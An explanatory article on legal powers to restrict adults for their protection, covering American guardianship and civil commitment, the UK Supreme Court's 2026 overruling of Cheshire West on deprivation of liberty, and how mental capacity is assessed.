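# Guardianship, conservatorship and involuntary commitment as precedents for protective confinement

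## Legal powers to restrict adults for protection

Most legal systems allow someone to restrict an adult for that adult's own safety. A court can appoint a guardian who decides where a man with dementia will live. Police can bring a woman in a mental health crisis to a hospital, and doctors can keep her there for some days without her consent. Neither person needs to have committed a crime. The restriction is based on someone else's judgment of what would otherwise happen to them or to the people around them. Details vary by country and, in the United States, by state, but common arrangements include guardianship, civil commitment, emergency psychiatric holds, adult protective services, and the special commitment of people whom a court considers dangerous.

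### Parens patriae and police power

American lawyers derive these arrangements from two powers of the state. *Parens patriae* (Latin, roughly "parent of the country") is the power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Police power, which is not specific to police officers, is the power to restrict people in order to protect others; quarantine is an old example. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the US Supreme Court that parens patriae lets the state care for citizens whose emotional disorders leave them unable to care for themselves, and that police power lets it protect the community from mentally ill people who are dangerous.

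A guardianship case from Queens, New York, rested on parens patriae alone. In *It's completely unconstitutional*, the campaigner Marian Kornicki (2026) retells it from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. A woman's father died and left her a house with a reverse mortgage of more than $266,000 that she had not known about. She had no job, and the house went into foreclosure. Someone worried about her called the city's Adult Protective Services, and a nurse practitioner diagnosed depression, anxiety and a dependent personality disorder. To stave off eviction, a city lawyer asked a judge in January 2010 to declare her incapacitated and appoint a guardian for her money and housing, and the judge agreed. The city argued that she could not manage her own affairs, not that she was a danger to others.

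Police power is clearest when a state detains people who have already served a prison sentence for a sex crime. At least 20 states and the federal government do this, according to Emily Widra's *Involuntary commitment* (2026), a critical survey for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group. These laws usually require a conviction for a listed offense, a qualifying mental condition, and a high probability that the condition will lead to new offenses. They protect possible future victims, and the test does not consider whether confinement would benefit the detained person.

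Frank Addington's case involved both powers. Police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother, and she petitioned for his indefinite commitment. Witnesses for Texas described serious delusions, repeated threats against both parents, and assaults on people in hospital. Two psychiatrists thought he was probably dangerous to himself and to others. The trial judge asked the jury whether he required hospitalization "for his own welfare and protection or the protection of others", and the jury answered yes. Because the question joined the two grounds with "or", the verdict doesn't show which power sent him to Austin State Hospital. The Supreme Court took the case on a separate point, how sure a jury has to be. England's Mental Health Act has the same two grounds, allowing hospitals to detain people in the interests of their own health or safety, or to protect others, according to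 *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26*.

The ground for detaining someone affects how to judge whether the detention succeeded. When a person is held for his own welfare, it is fair to ask whether he is better off afterwards, but detention for other people's safety can fully achieve its purpose and still ruin his life.

### The main regimes

The table gives the usual American pattern. Individual states depart from it at almost every point.

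| Regime | Who starts it | Who decides | What the person loses | How it formally ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship or conservatorship | A relative, hospital, public agency or other concerned person, by petition | A judge | Authority over personal decisions, property or both | The person's death, expiry of a temporary order, or restoration by the court |
| Civil commitment | Relatives, clinicians or police, by petition; in many states any adult | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Freedom to leave a hospital | Expiry of the order, or discharge by the court or, in some states, the treatment team |
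| Emergency hold | Police or a clinician; in some states a judge | An examining clinician | Freedom to leave, typically for up to 72 hours | Release, voluntary admission, or a petition for commitment |
| Adult protective services | Anyone who reports suspected abuse, neglect or self-neglect | The agency investigates; a court decides on compulsion | Nothing from the investigation itself; a court may then impose services or a guardian | The agency closes the case, or a court order takes its place |
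| Special commitment after a sex-crime sentence | A prosecutor | A court, after a civil trial | Liberty, with no fixed limit | A court order for release, often with conditions |

Of these powers, guardianship affects the most parts of daily life. In many states a "guardian" makes personal and health care decisions and a "conservator" handles money, though the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* notes that the terms vary; in California even a mental health order over the person is a conservatorship. A plenary guardian may make every decision that state law allows a guardian to make, while a limited guardian has only the powers the court lists. The *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, states in its findings that most guardianships are plenary and that courts very rarely restore people's rights. In many states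 the person may also lose the right to vote, either automatically or at a judge's discretion, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A guardian can often choose where the person lives, so the person may be placed in a locked building without a commitment hearing. Courts are supposed to monitor guardians after appointing them, partly because some steal from or neglect the people in their charge.

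Emergency holds and civil commitment form a sequence. Under Florida's Baker Act, which *Emergency Involuntary Psychiatric Examinations in Florida* describes as typical of state laws, a mental health professional, a police officer or a judge can start an examination lasting up to 72 hours. To keep the patient longer, the hospital needs further legal authority. Widra reports that in 2023 California recorded about 81,000 detentions of 72 hours, 42,000 initial 14-day hospitalizations, a little over 4,000 of 30 days and 38 of 180 days. These figures count detentions, and one person may account for several. Most detentions under mental health law are therefore short, and a study of long-stay patients would miss nearly all of them.

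In 38 states any adult can petition for someone's psychiatric commitment, and in 44 states and the District of Columbia an extension requires a new court order. More than two-thirds of states also allow commitment for drug or alcohol use. Initial terms for these commitments run from 14 days in some states to a year in one, and courts can renew them. In 2019 Massachusetts used jails or prisons to hold three out of four men committed for substance use, though they faced no criminal charge. Courts can also order a milder form of commitment, "assisted outpatient treatment", which requires someone to accept treatment while living at home. Some legal scholars whom Widra quotes doubt that either of the traditional powers can justify it, since the people under these orders are by definition no immediate danger to themselves or anyone else.

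Adult protective services agencies, unlike the rest, mostly find cases. They take reports, investigate and offer help, which an adult with mental capacity can generally refuse. To compel someone, the agency goes to court, as it did in Queens.

Special commitment, by contrast, starts from a criminal record. A mental health professional usually evaluates the prisoner before release, but prosecutors can petition for commitment even without a supporting medical finding. The diagnosis is typically a paraphilia, a disorder of sexual interest, and seldom a major mental illness such as schizophrenia. Commitment can also follow a successful insanity defense. The defendant normally goes straight to a hospital, even if his mental state has changed since the offense, and usually stays until a court releases him.

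Since 2025, US state and federal governments have been widening several of these powers. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) covers legal reforms in New York, California and Minnesota. Widra lists a July 2025 federal executive order calling for broader commitment of homeless people who cannot care for themselves, and a March 2026 plan by the Justice and Veterans Affairs departments to seek guardianship over "vulnerable" veterans in acute-care facilities.

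### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may compel a member of a civilized community only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. This harm principle permits the police power, but it would rule out parens patriae if it applied to everyone. Mill limited it to adults in possession of their faculties, and he accepted that people who still need others to look after them also need protection from their own actions. Guardianship fits this exception if courts use it only for people who cannot decide for themselves.

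The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a working definition of paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because the interferer believes it will do that person good. The word "only" makes the definition hard to apply when motives are mixed, as with Addington's mother, who presumably wanted him to get better and also wanted to be safe from him.

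In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. Suppose there is no time to warn him, or no shared language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to hold him back even then.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built this distinction into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986), which Richard Arneson explains and then attacks in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, the protection of competent adults from the results of their own fully voluntary choices. He accepted soft paternalism, the protection of people from choices that are not voluntary, because he thought such choices were no more a person's own than choices somebody else made for them. Coercion, factual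 mistakes, emotional states that prevent clear thinking, and bad reasoning can all make a choice less than voluntary. Few choices are free of all of these, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, with a higher standard when the possible harm was graver and harder to reverse. A person could therefore be free to refuse a flu shot but not, in the same state of mind, a life-saving operation.

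On this account, later gratitude does not justify an interference. Whether a choice is voluntary depends on how the person made it at the time, so stopping someone who chose freely is hard paternalism, even if he comes to approve of it ten years later.

Arneson thinks Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanatical. He argues that any right can be infringed in trivial ways, and that here the person whose right is infringed is also the one who would benefit. If a slight interference would spare someone an enormous loss, refusing to interfere looks like following the rule for its own sake. He also doubts that voluntary choices reflect a person's settled character as closely as Feinberg supposed, since people sometimes act freely against their own values, and for some people impulsiveness is itself part of their settled character.

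Feinberg's argument concerned criminal prohibitions and did not extend to guardianship or commitment, but his terms are useful there too. On paper, guardianship law is soft paternalism, because the judge must first find that the person cannot make or communicate decisions. In practice, an assessor who dislikes a choice may treat it as proof that the person cannot choose. Commitment law is harder to classify. The Texas statute listed three questions for Addington's jury, the last of which was whether he was mentally incompetent, but the trial judge put only the other two. The jury therefore sent him to a hospital indefinitely without deciding whether he could choose for himself, which a soft paternalist would need to know.

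### How many people these powers affect

Nobody knows how many American adults have a guardian. The usual figure is 1.3 million cases. *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) calls this the best estimate and traces it to uneven reports from selected states. Earlier estimates were no more reliable. The National Center on Elder Abuse lists an Associated Press figure of 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people in 1987, then 1.5 million adults in 2011 and 1.3 million open cases in 2016. Researchers at the National Center for State Courts called their 2011 figure a "best guess". They based it on data from four states and left out conservatorships, as the center's page *Limitations of "official" statistics* explains. The drop between 2011 and 2016 is therefore not evidence that guardianship declined. By 2026 the sponsors of the Senate bill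 were treating the ten-year-old rough estimate as a minimum, writing that "at least" 1.3 million people live under guardianship or some other protective arrangement.

The main reason for the gap is that courts keep records to finish cases. An ordinary lawsuit ends when the judge rules, but a guardianship begins with the ruling and may run for decades. *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with state court experts, found that clerks in some states mark the case "closed" on the day the judge appoints the guardian. It compares the typical case management system to a giant calendar that holds filing dates and hearings; to learn anything else, someone has to open the file. Some courts count adult guardianships together with those of minors or with the estates of the dead, and some leave out cases older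 than their software. In many states the central court office cannot tell locally funded courts what to record. The federal government does not fill the gap either; it does not regulate guardianship, as *Elder Abuse* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, points out.

Court officials in at least 14 states told Teaster's team that they could readily produce a statewide total, which very few could do in 2018. The Legal Services Corporation, a federally funded legal aid body, has begun tracking guardianship filings and decisions itself.

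Data on civil commitment are only slightly better. In *Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment* (2025), the most complete count so far, Mustafa Karakus and colleagues collected figures for 2010 to 2022 from 32 states and the District of Columbia. Rates rose significantly in nine of those states and the District, and fell significantly in none. The average was about 214 commitments per 100,000 people, with a range from 13.5 in Tennessee to 876 in Florida, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Civil Commitment Rates Vary Dramatically Across States* (2025). Karakus and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences in how states define and collect their data. Health authorities also reported much higher rates than courts did. Officials in seven of the 18 missing states said that no state office counted commitments.

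National totals depend heavily on what one includes. Widra puts forced hospitalizations at hundreds of thousands a year. The economic study *A Danger to Self and Others* reports that involuntary hospitalization is 2.4 times as common as death from cancer, which would mean about 1.4 million a year, given some 600,000 cancer deaths. A total that high presumably includes short emergency holds. Far fewer people are confined under the special regimes. Widra counts over 6,000 people detained after their sentences for sex crimes, and estimates that about 7,900 are in hospital on any given day after verdicts of insanity or "guilty but mentally ill".

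*Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* records 52,731 new detentions in England during the year. In more than a fifth of them, the patient was already in hospital when the detention began.

Guardianship, conservatorship and involuntary commitment provide a long but patchy record of what happens when one party gains the power to restrict another for safety and must act on a guess about the future. Any human or AI with that power would have to make the same kind of guess and could be wrong in the same ways.

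## What counts as confinement

American guardians can often put someone in a locked building without a hearing. In Europe, such a placement may need separate legal authority, depending on whether it amounts to a "deprivation of liberty" under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5 allows states to detain people "of unsound mind", among other groups, but only under a procedure set by law, and anyone detained can have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. People under lighter restrictions do not get these protections, though they have others.

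The hardest cases involve people who seem content. An example would be a woman with dementia who lives in a care home with a locked front door. She is cheerful and has never asked to leave, but if she walked to the door, staff would steer her back to her chair. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court adopted a test under which she would count as deprived of her liberty. On 2 June 2026 the court unanimously decided that the test was wrong.

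### Article 5 and *Storck*

In *Storck v Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a deprivation of liberty has three elements. Sales and Simler (2026) set them out in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. The person is kept within a limited area for more than a trivial length of time (the "objective element"), the person has not validly consented to this (the "subjective element"), and the state is directly or indirectly responsible for the confinement.

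State responsibility is rarely hard to show in care cases. It can be enough that officials know a private party is confining someone, according to *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), a summary by three barristers who had appeared on opposing sides of the case. Confinement is harder to show because the Strasbourg judges treat the difference between depriving someone of liberty and merely restricting their movement as one of degree or intensity. Since *Guzzardi v Italy* (1981), they have looked at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff or officials apply them, and no single factor is decisive. A prisoner in a cell is clearly confined. For the woman in the care home, it is uncertain whether a locked door and a guiding hand amount to confinement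 and whether her cheerfulness counts as consent.

### Bournewood and the safeguards

HL was an autistic man with a profound mental disability who lacked the capacity to consent to hospital admission. Bournewood Hospital, a secure psychiatric hospital, admitted him "informally", without using its powers under mental health law. In *HL v United Kingdom* (2004) the Strasbourg court held that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty, and that this was arbitrary because no legal procedure governed what it did. HL could seek judicial review or habeas corpus in a British court, but neither gave him a proper review of whether he needed to be there.

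Parliament responded in 2007 with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS). When a hospital or care home in England or Wales needs to deprive someone of liberty, outside assessors check whether the person lacks capacity to decide about staying there and whether detention is in the person's best interests. The person gets a representative, may have an independent advocate, and can challenge the detention in court. The scheme covers only hospitals and care homes. Detention elsewhere, such as in a foster home or a supported flat, requires an order from the Court of Protection, which deals with adults who lack capacity.

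The Mental Capacity Act defines deprivation of liberty only by reference to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so judges had to decide what counts as deprivation of liberty, and therefore how many people needed the Act's safeguards.

### *Cheshire West* and the acid test

In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the Supreme Court held that three people living outside hospitals and registered care homes were deprived of their liberty. MIG lived with a foster carer, MEG in a small NHS home for young people, and a man known as P in a staffed house. All three lacked capacity to decide where to live, and none could go out without permission and close supervision. Lady Hale proposed an "acid test", which she drew from the HL judgment and the cases after it. Under this test, a person is deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not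 free to leave.

Under this test it did not matter whether the person objected, how normal the home was, or why the staff had imposed the restrictions. Lady Hale reasoned that liberty must mean the same for disabled people as for everyone else, so a locked door that would imprison a person without disabilities also imprisons a disabled person, however pleasant the surroundings. "A gilded cage is still a cage", she wrote. The majority also had a practical concern that, unless these placements legally counted as deprivations of liberty, nobody could be confident that an independent person would review them regularly.

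Staff could apply the test without much argument. The charities that intervened in the case had wanted this because professionals had been badly confused about what counted. But the test covered a great many people. Souresh and Cairns (2026), in *A new era for detention in care*, quote the Supreme Court's later figures, which show that referrals for a DoLS authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before the judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24, about 24 times as many. According to the court, the test classed over 400,000 people across the UK as deprived of liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports a backlog of more than 123,000 cases, and an estimate by the Law Commission, the official law reform body, that full compliance would cost about £2.2 billion a year.

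The right to a review had little practical effect for someone in that queue. If a resident met the acid test and no authorisation was in force, the home was detaining her without a lawful procedure, the same fault that the European Court of Human Rights had found in HL's case. Councils had to choose whom to assess first, and still do. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) records that in July 2026 the association of adult social services directors updated its tool for ranking new requests.

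The threshold question also required little scrutiny. In *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (Burrows, 2026), a Court of Protection judge observes that the old test required some understanding of a person's care plan, "but not much". None of this measures the quality of the full assessments, but the figures do show that a large share of the people entitled to one were still waiting for it.

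### Why the Supreme Court changed its mind

The 2026 case began with a draft code of practice in which Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to tell professionals that people without capacity could consent to confinement by showing, in words or conduct, that they were content with it. This contradicted the usual reading of *Cheshire West*, so the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could lawfully issue the code. Lawyers call the case AGNI, after her office. She did not ask the court to reconsider the acid test, but the UK health secretary intervened and asked it to.

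All seven judges agreed to overrule *Cheshire West*. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists six errors in the earlier decision:

1. The acid test is not sufficient by itself. Supervision and lack of freedom to leave remain relevant, but a court must weigh everything in the person's actual situation.
2. A person's compliance or lack of objection can bear on whether there is any confinement at all. The 2014 majority had called it irrelevant to that question.
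3. The setting matters. The acid test drew no distinction between a high-security prison and a person's own home.
4. Some people cannot leave because of their own condition, and nobody is stopping them. The judges approved an earlier ruling about a 12-year-old girl with such profound disabilities that she could neither leave nor form a wish to.
5. The purpose of a restriction can matter, though a protective purpose does not settle the question.
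6. Lacking the legal capacity to decide about one's care is not the same as being unable to give valid consent under Article 5.

The point about people who cannot leave is fairly easy to accept, because the girl could not go anywhere even without supervision. The point about purpose is harder to accept. Almost everyone who confines a disabled person for protection can point to a protective purpose, as Bournewood Hospital could, and independent review exists partly to check whether they are right. Sales and Simler limited the point by giving purpose weight only where the situation is already far from a prison cell.

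They also accepted that what would happen if someone tried to leave can count. A temporarily unconscious prisoner may still be deprived of liberty, because the guards would stop him leaving when he woke. Staff would stop the woman with dementia too, but her case differs mainly in its setting and in her attitude to being there. The judges called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors so that people who can't look after themselves don't wander into the street. Under their approach, she is probably not deprived of her liberty.

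The court intervened partly because public authorities cannot appeal to Strasbourg, so if British judges read Article 5 too generously, no council could get the mistake corrected. The new ruling has a similar problem in the other direction. Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal it to Strasbourg, because a reference about a draft code has no individual victim. Someone who later loses their own case might be able to go there.

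### Consent without capacity

Mental capacity in British law means, roughly, being able to understand and weigh the information relevant to a decision and to communicate a choice. Consent under Article 5 now requires much less. A person can give it if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and shows, not necessarily in words, that she accepts them. A court may find tacit consent if she understands where she is and has a realistic chance to object but doesn't. But acquiescence alone may not be enough, and it carries less weight if staff are giving her sedatives that could suppress an objection. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude.

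The judges drew this account from Strasbourg cases. In *Shtukaturov v Russia* the government argued that a man was in hospital voluntarily because his guardian had agreed to it. The Strasbourg court looked at the man's behaviour and found that he had not consented. In *Mihailovs v Latvia* the court took the same approach but treated a man's apparent acceptance of a care home as tacit agreement to live there.

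Kelly and colleagues note that the court also suggested that when a person cannot express any view, the view of whoever has authority to decide for them might sometimes stand in for their consent. No party had argued for this. If later judges adopt it, a guardian's agreement could remove a safeguard that would otherwise check the guardian.

The argument for the new approach is partly about respect. On the usual reading of *Cheshire West*, a resident's happiness with her home had no bearing on whether she was detained there. Sales and Simler thought it arbitrary to disregard the views of every adult without capacity because some struggle to express any. The Attorney General added that under the safeguards, officials intrude on the lives of people who are happy where they are, and of their families, and that the safeguards use up money a strained care system needs.

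Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had urged the court not to do this. They argued that deciding someone has consented leaves every restriction in place and takes away only her representation and her access to a judge. They also doubted that anyone could identify consent reliably. A person may go along with a placement for fear of what will happen otherwise, hide distress, or give the answer a questioner seems to want. "Behaviour that challenges" may be a protest against the restrictions or part of a condition. Wishes also change, and it isn't clear how much change should cancel consent.

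The charities also made a more technical objection. British law assesses capacity one decision at a time, so an assessor will already have found that this person cannot decide about this placement. The charities thought it made no sense to then say that she had consented to it. They said the Strasbourg idea fits better where a legal system removes a person's capacity wholesale and a court then asks what the person could in fact understand. The judges answered that Article 5 consent concerns how people experience their situation, not whether they can make an informed decision about it. This answer is consistent, but it turns consent into something close to contentment, even though a person can be content in an unsuitable placement.

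Charities called the Supreme Court's ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Handcock (2026) in *Supreme Court decision in Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference*. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) draws on Magna Carta to argue that the court may have permitted a breach of the rule that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land.

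The court thought people would still be protected by the right to private and family life in Article 8 of the Convention, by councils' duty to investigate safeguarding concerns, and by the care plan reviews councils are expected to carry out every year. The health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns staff not to treat compliance as automatic consent. It lists attempts to leave and pushing carers away as possible objections, and tells staff to refer doubtful cases. The department still expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly in the long run.

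### Cases under the new test

BW is a young autistic woman with a history of trauma. She doesn't speak in some situations but writes fluently and at length. She rents her own flat in a supported living service and holds the key; staff have one only for emergencies. She can go out whenever she likes with a member of staff, and sometimes alone under an agreed plan. Potential sexual partners must pass a domestic violence check, and two people who did not pass may not see her. The Court of Protection has found that she lacks capacity for most major decisions, though she says she has "capacity in everything".

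BW's council argued that her circumstances were a long way from a prison cell and that its authority to deprive her of liberty could simply expire. Judge Hilder disagreed at a hearing on 27 October 2026, which Open Justice Court of Protection describes in *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026). BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do", and the judge called her case the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

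AR, the man in Judge Burrows's case, lives under much tighter physical control. He is 25, has autism and a moderate to severe learning disability, and communicates by signs and gestures. Someone is with him at all times, and two staff go with him when he leaves the house. The doors and garden gate are locked, the windows open only partway, and there are cameras in the communal areas. He has tried to open the gate and climb onto the roof, and he has refused to unpack a suitcase he brought from his parents' house. He goes swimming and plays adventure golf, and he sleeps and eats better than before. His social worker could find no clear sign that he objected to the arrangements or accepted them.

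On 4 September Judge Burrows held that AR was not deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions were for his own good, his home was relatively normal for someone with his needs, and he would need similar supervision anywhere. The decision did not rest on consent. The judge found that AR could show pleasure and distress, but saw little evidence that he understood the choice between living there and elsewhere.

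The two cases partly support the charities' fear. AR, who cannot open the gate, has lost the safeguards that BW keeps even though she has the key to her own door. BW's clear objection explains much of the difference, but AR's disabilities make it hard for anyone to know whether he objects. Judge Burrows noted that comparing a man only with others who have the same disabilities comes close to the approach that the 2014 court had thought discriminatory because it seemed to give the most disabled people the least protection.

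Results are also harder to predict. In an Oxfordshire case in July, a woman was in supported living with locked outer doors and a sensor on the front door. According to Reeds Solicitors' *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court’s Decision in AGNI*, everyone agreed that she was deprived of her liberty. That agreement makes the case a weak guide to what counts as a deprivation of liberty.

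Whether sedation deprives a patient of liberty can depend on whether it is used to override her objection. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) describes a November case about AB, a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean section. Doctors planned to sedate her on the way to the operating theatre. The judge considered that this would not deprive AB of her liberty, since the drugs were meant to keep her calm in a strange place. But the judge wrote that AB might well be deprived of her liberty if the drugs were used to override a strong objection to the operation.

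So a great deal depends on what people record about the person's behaviour. Judges now want more of this evidence. Loomes-Quinn (2026) describes a case in which Judge Hilder ordered a narrative account with a description of the home and an itemised list of restrictions. Even a careful assessor can lack the facts. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a case in which a council's very experienced assessor decided that a care home resident called TW was not deprived of her liberty, although the assessor had been unable to meet her. TW had repeatedly objected to the placement. By the time of the hearing, the council no longer relied on the assessment and took a neutral position.

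Often the only people who see the behaviour every day are the staff who apply the restrictions. Judge Burrows, who had been a junior barrister in *Cheshire West*, recalled that care workers in that case rewrote P's records after a hearing. They removed mentions of P trying to hit staff and of a worker holding him while he tried to pull off his incontinence pad. Under the 2026 test, a judge would look to those entries for signs of objection. The changes came to light because a colleague reported them, and the court, which was already hearing the case, appointed an independent social worker to investigate.

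AR's case will not automatically return to court. Judge Burrows decided against ordering a review, partly because the council had offered to pay for an independent advocate for twelve months.

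## Incapacity, unwise choices and self-neglect

Other people can decide where BW lives and whom she sees because the Court of Protection considers that she lacks the mental capacity to decide for herself. Outside mental health law, English officials can generally overrule an adult for her own good only if she lacks mental capacity. American judges make a similar finding before they appoint a guardian. Officials and judges therefore have to tell whether a person is unable to choose or is making a choice that looks terrible.

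The case of Miss B. shows how hard it can be to tell incapacity from an unwise choice. *Protective Services for the Elderly* (Regan and Springer, 1977), a working paper for a US Senate committee, opens with it. Miss B. was 75 and lived in a ten-room house with 14 dogs and a cat. The house was filthy and the dogs were starving. She had diabetes and ulcerated legs, ate badly, begged food from neighbors and resisted medical care. She had worked as a secretary until she was 68 and had cared for her mother, a brother and a sister in their last illnesses. Her caseworkers thought her more intelligent than average, with most of her mental abilities intact, but she denied that the house was in a bad state.

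### Status, outcome and function

The Law Commission's 1995 report on mental incapacity distinguished three tests for deciding when to overrule someone, based on status, outcome and function.

A status test treats people as incapable because they belong to a certain group, such as people diagnosed with dementia or the very old. American guardianship statutes once commonly listed "advanced age" as a ground. The test is quick, and two assessors with the same medical file will usually agree. But a diagnosis provides little evidence of whether someone can make a particular decision. In 1993 an English judge heard the case of C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. C had gangrene in his foot and falsely believed that he had once been a great doctor. A surgeon put his chance of survival at 15% without a below-knee amputation, which C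 refused. The judge found that C had understood the advice and reached a clear decision, and ruled that nobody could amputate without his consent.

A status test also misses people whom no doctor has diagnosed. *Impact of a collaboration revolving around virtual capacity evaluations* reports video assessments of 54 American adult protective services clients, whose average age was 79. Clinicians judged that 38 of them had impaired capacity for medical and financial decisions, but only 13 of those 38 already had a dementia diagnosis.

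An outcome test looks at the choice itself or the conditions that result from it. Britain came close to this with section 47 of the National Assistance Act 1948, which let magistrates order the removal of people who were old, infirm or gravely ill, lived in insanitary conditions and were not getting proper care. Nobody had to show that they lacked capacity. Miss B. would have been an obvious candidate for removal. Parliament abolished the power in England with the Care Act 2014. The usual objection to an outcome test is that it lets people decide for themselves only when the assessor agrees with their choice.

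In a functional test, the assessor checks whether the person can take in the relevant facts, reason with them and reach a choice, whatever that choice is. The Law Commission recommended this approach, and Parliament adopted it in the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

### The English test, step by step

The Act applies to people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. An assessor who follows it goes through roughly these steps:

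1. Identify the decision and the time at which the person has to make it. Nobody lacks capacity in general. Miss B. might be able to decide about her dogs and unable to decide about her legs.
2. Start from the presumption that she has capacity, and take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as simpler language or a better time of day.
3. Find out whether she can understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each option and of not deciding at all.
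4. Find out whether she can retain the information. Holding it for a short time may be enough.
5. Find out whether she can use or weigh it in reaching a decision.
6. Find out whether she can communicate the decision by any means, including a blink or a squeeze of the hand.
7. If she fails at any of these, decide whether the cause is an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, her mind or brain.

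The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. In 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed that the assessor first considers whether the person is able to make the decision, and then whether an impairment explains any inability. An assessor who starts from the diagnosis can easily revert to a status test.

The Act also says that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. A judge applied this rule in 2015 to a woman who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her. She had built her life around her looks, money and excitement, and did not want to live without them. Psychiatrists told the court that she could not weigh the hopeful prognosis. The judge thought that she had weighed it and given it little value, as she was entitled to do, and she died soon after the ruling.

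That case was decided on the "use or weigh" part of the test, which causes most of the difficulty. An assessor can check understanding by asking the person to explain the options back, but there is no equally good way to check weighing. If a woman is told that her leg is infected and says she would rather keep her house than go to hospital, she may have weighed the infection or ignored it. An assessor who cannot understand her reasons will be tempted to say that she ignored it. The functional test then starts to work like an outcome test, which judges capacity by the decision itself.

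Outcomes also affect whose capacity gets assessed. According to the code of practice issued under the Act, there may be cause for concern if a person repeatedly makes unwise decisions that put them at significant risk, or makes one that is obviously irrational or out of character. This is sensible, since such decisions can be early signs of dementia, but it means that people who accept help seldom have their capacity tested. Feinberg would have defended some of this, because he wanted choices to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm was graver. The Act, however, does not formally set a higher threshold for capacity when a decision is riskier.

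Self-neglect is also hard to assess because a person may be able to describe a task perfectly but not carry it out. Damage to the frontal parts of the brain can leave memory and speech intact while destroying the ability to plan, start and finish things. Someone with this damage might give a good answer when asked what she would do about an ulcer, then do nothing for six weeks. Aanand Naik and colleagues, American specialists in aging, have therefore proposed that assessors ask people to demonstrate as well as explain, for instance by changing the dressing. Under the English test, an assessor could reach a similar result by finding that the person can't use the information when she needs it. But many healthy people also fail to do what they say they will, so inaction alone doesn't show incapacity.

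### How far assessors agree

In 1997, Daniel Marson and colleagues tested whether physicians agree about capacity. Five physicians experienced in assessing people with dementia watched videotapes of 16 healthy older adults and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease being interviewed about a medical decision. The physicians reached 98% agreement about the healthy adults and 56% about the patients. For the patients, kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

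These cases were chosen to be hard, since doctors might reasonably differ about people with mild dementia. The physicians also had no common definition. In a follow-up in 2000, Marson's team had physicians judge each patient against specific legal standards before giving an overall opinion, and agreement about the patients with Alzheimer's disease rose to 76%, with a kappa of 0.48. Ruth Cairns and colleagues found much higher agreement in a London psychiatric hospital in 2005. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 patients using a structured interview, and their judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Part of the improvement probably came from the mix of patients, because a psychiatric ward includes people who are plainly able or plainly unable to decide.

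A 2011 review by Laura Sessums and colleagues found that physicians who were not looking for incapacity recognized it in only 42% of the patients who had it. So a hospital may let some patients sign consent forms they don't understand, but call a psychiatrist to assess a patient with similar abilities who refuses treatment.

High agreement between assessors would not prove them right, because there is no laboratory test for capacity and researchers usually measure one judgment against a more careful one. The studies do support giving assessors a defined decision to assess, set questions and a legal standard. In the middle range of capacity, where most disputes arise, the result can still depend on who does the assessment.

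### Best interests and substituted judgment

After a finding of incapacity, someone else has to decide for the person. English law requires this decision-maker to act in the person's best interests. American states often prefer substituted judgment, which means trying to make the decision the person would have made. The two standards lead to different decisions when the person would have chosen something bad for herself.

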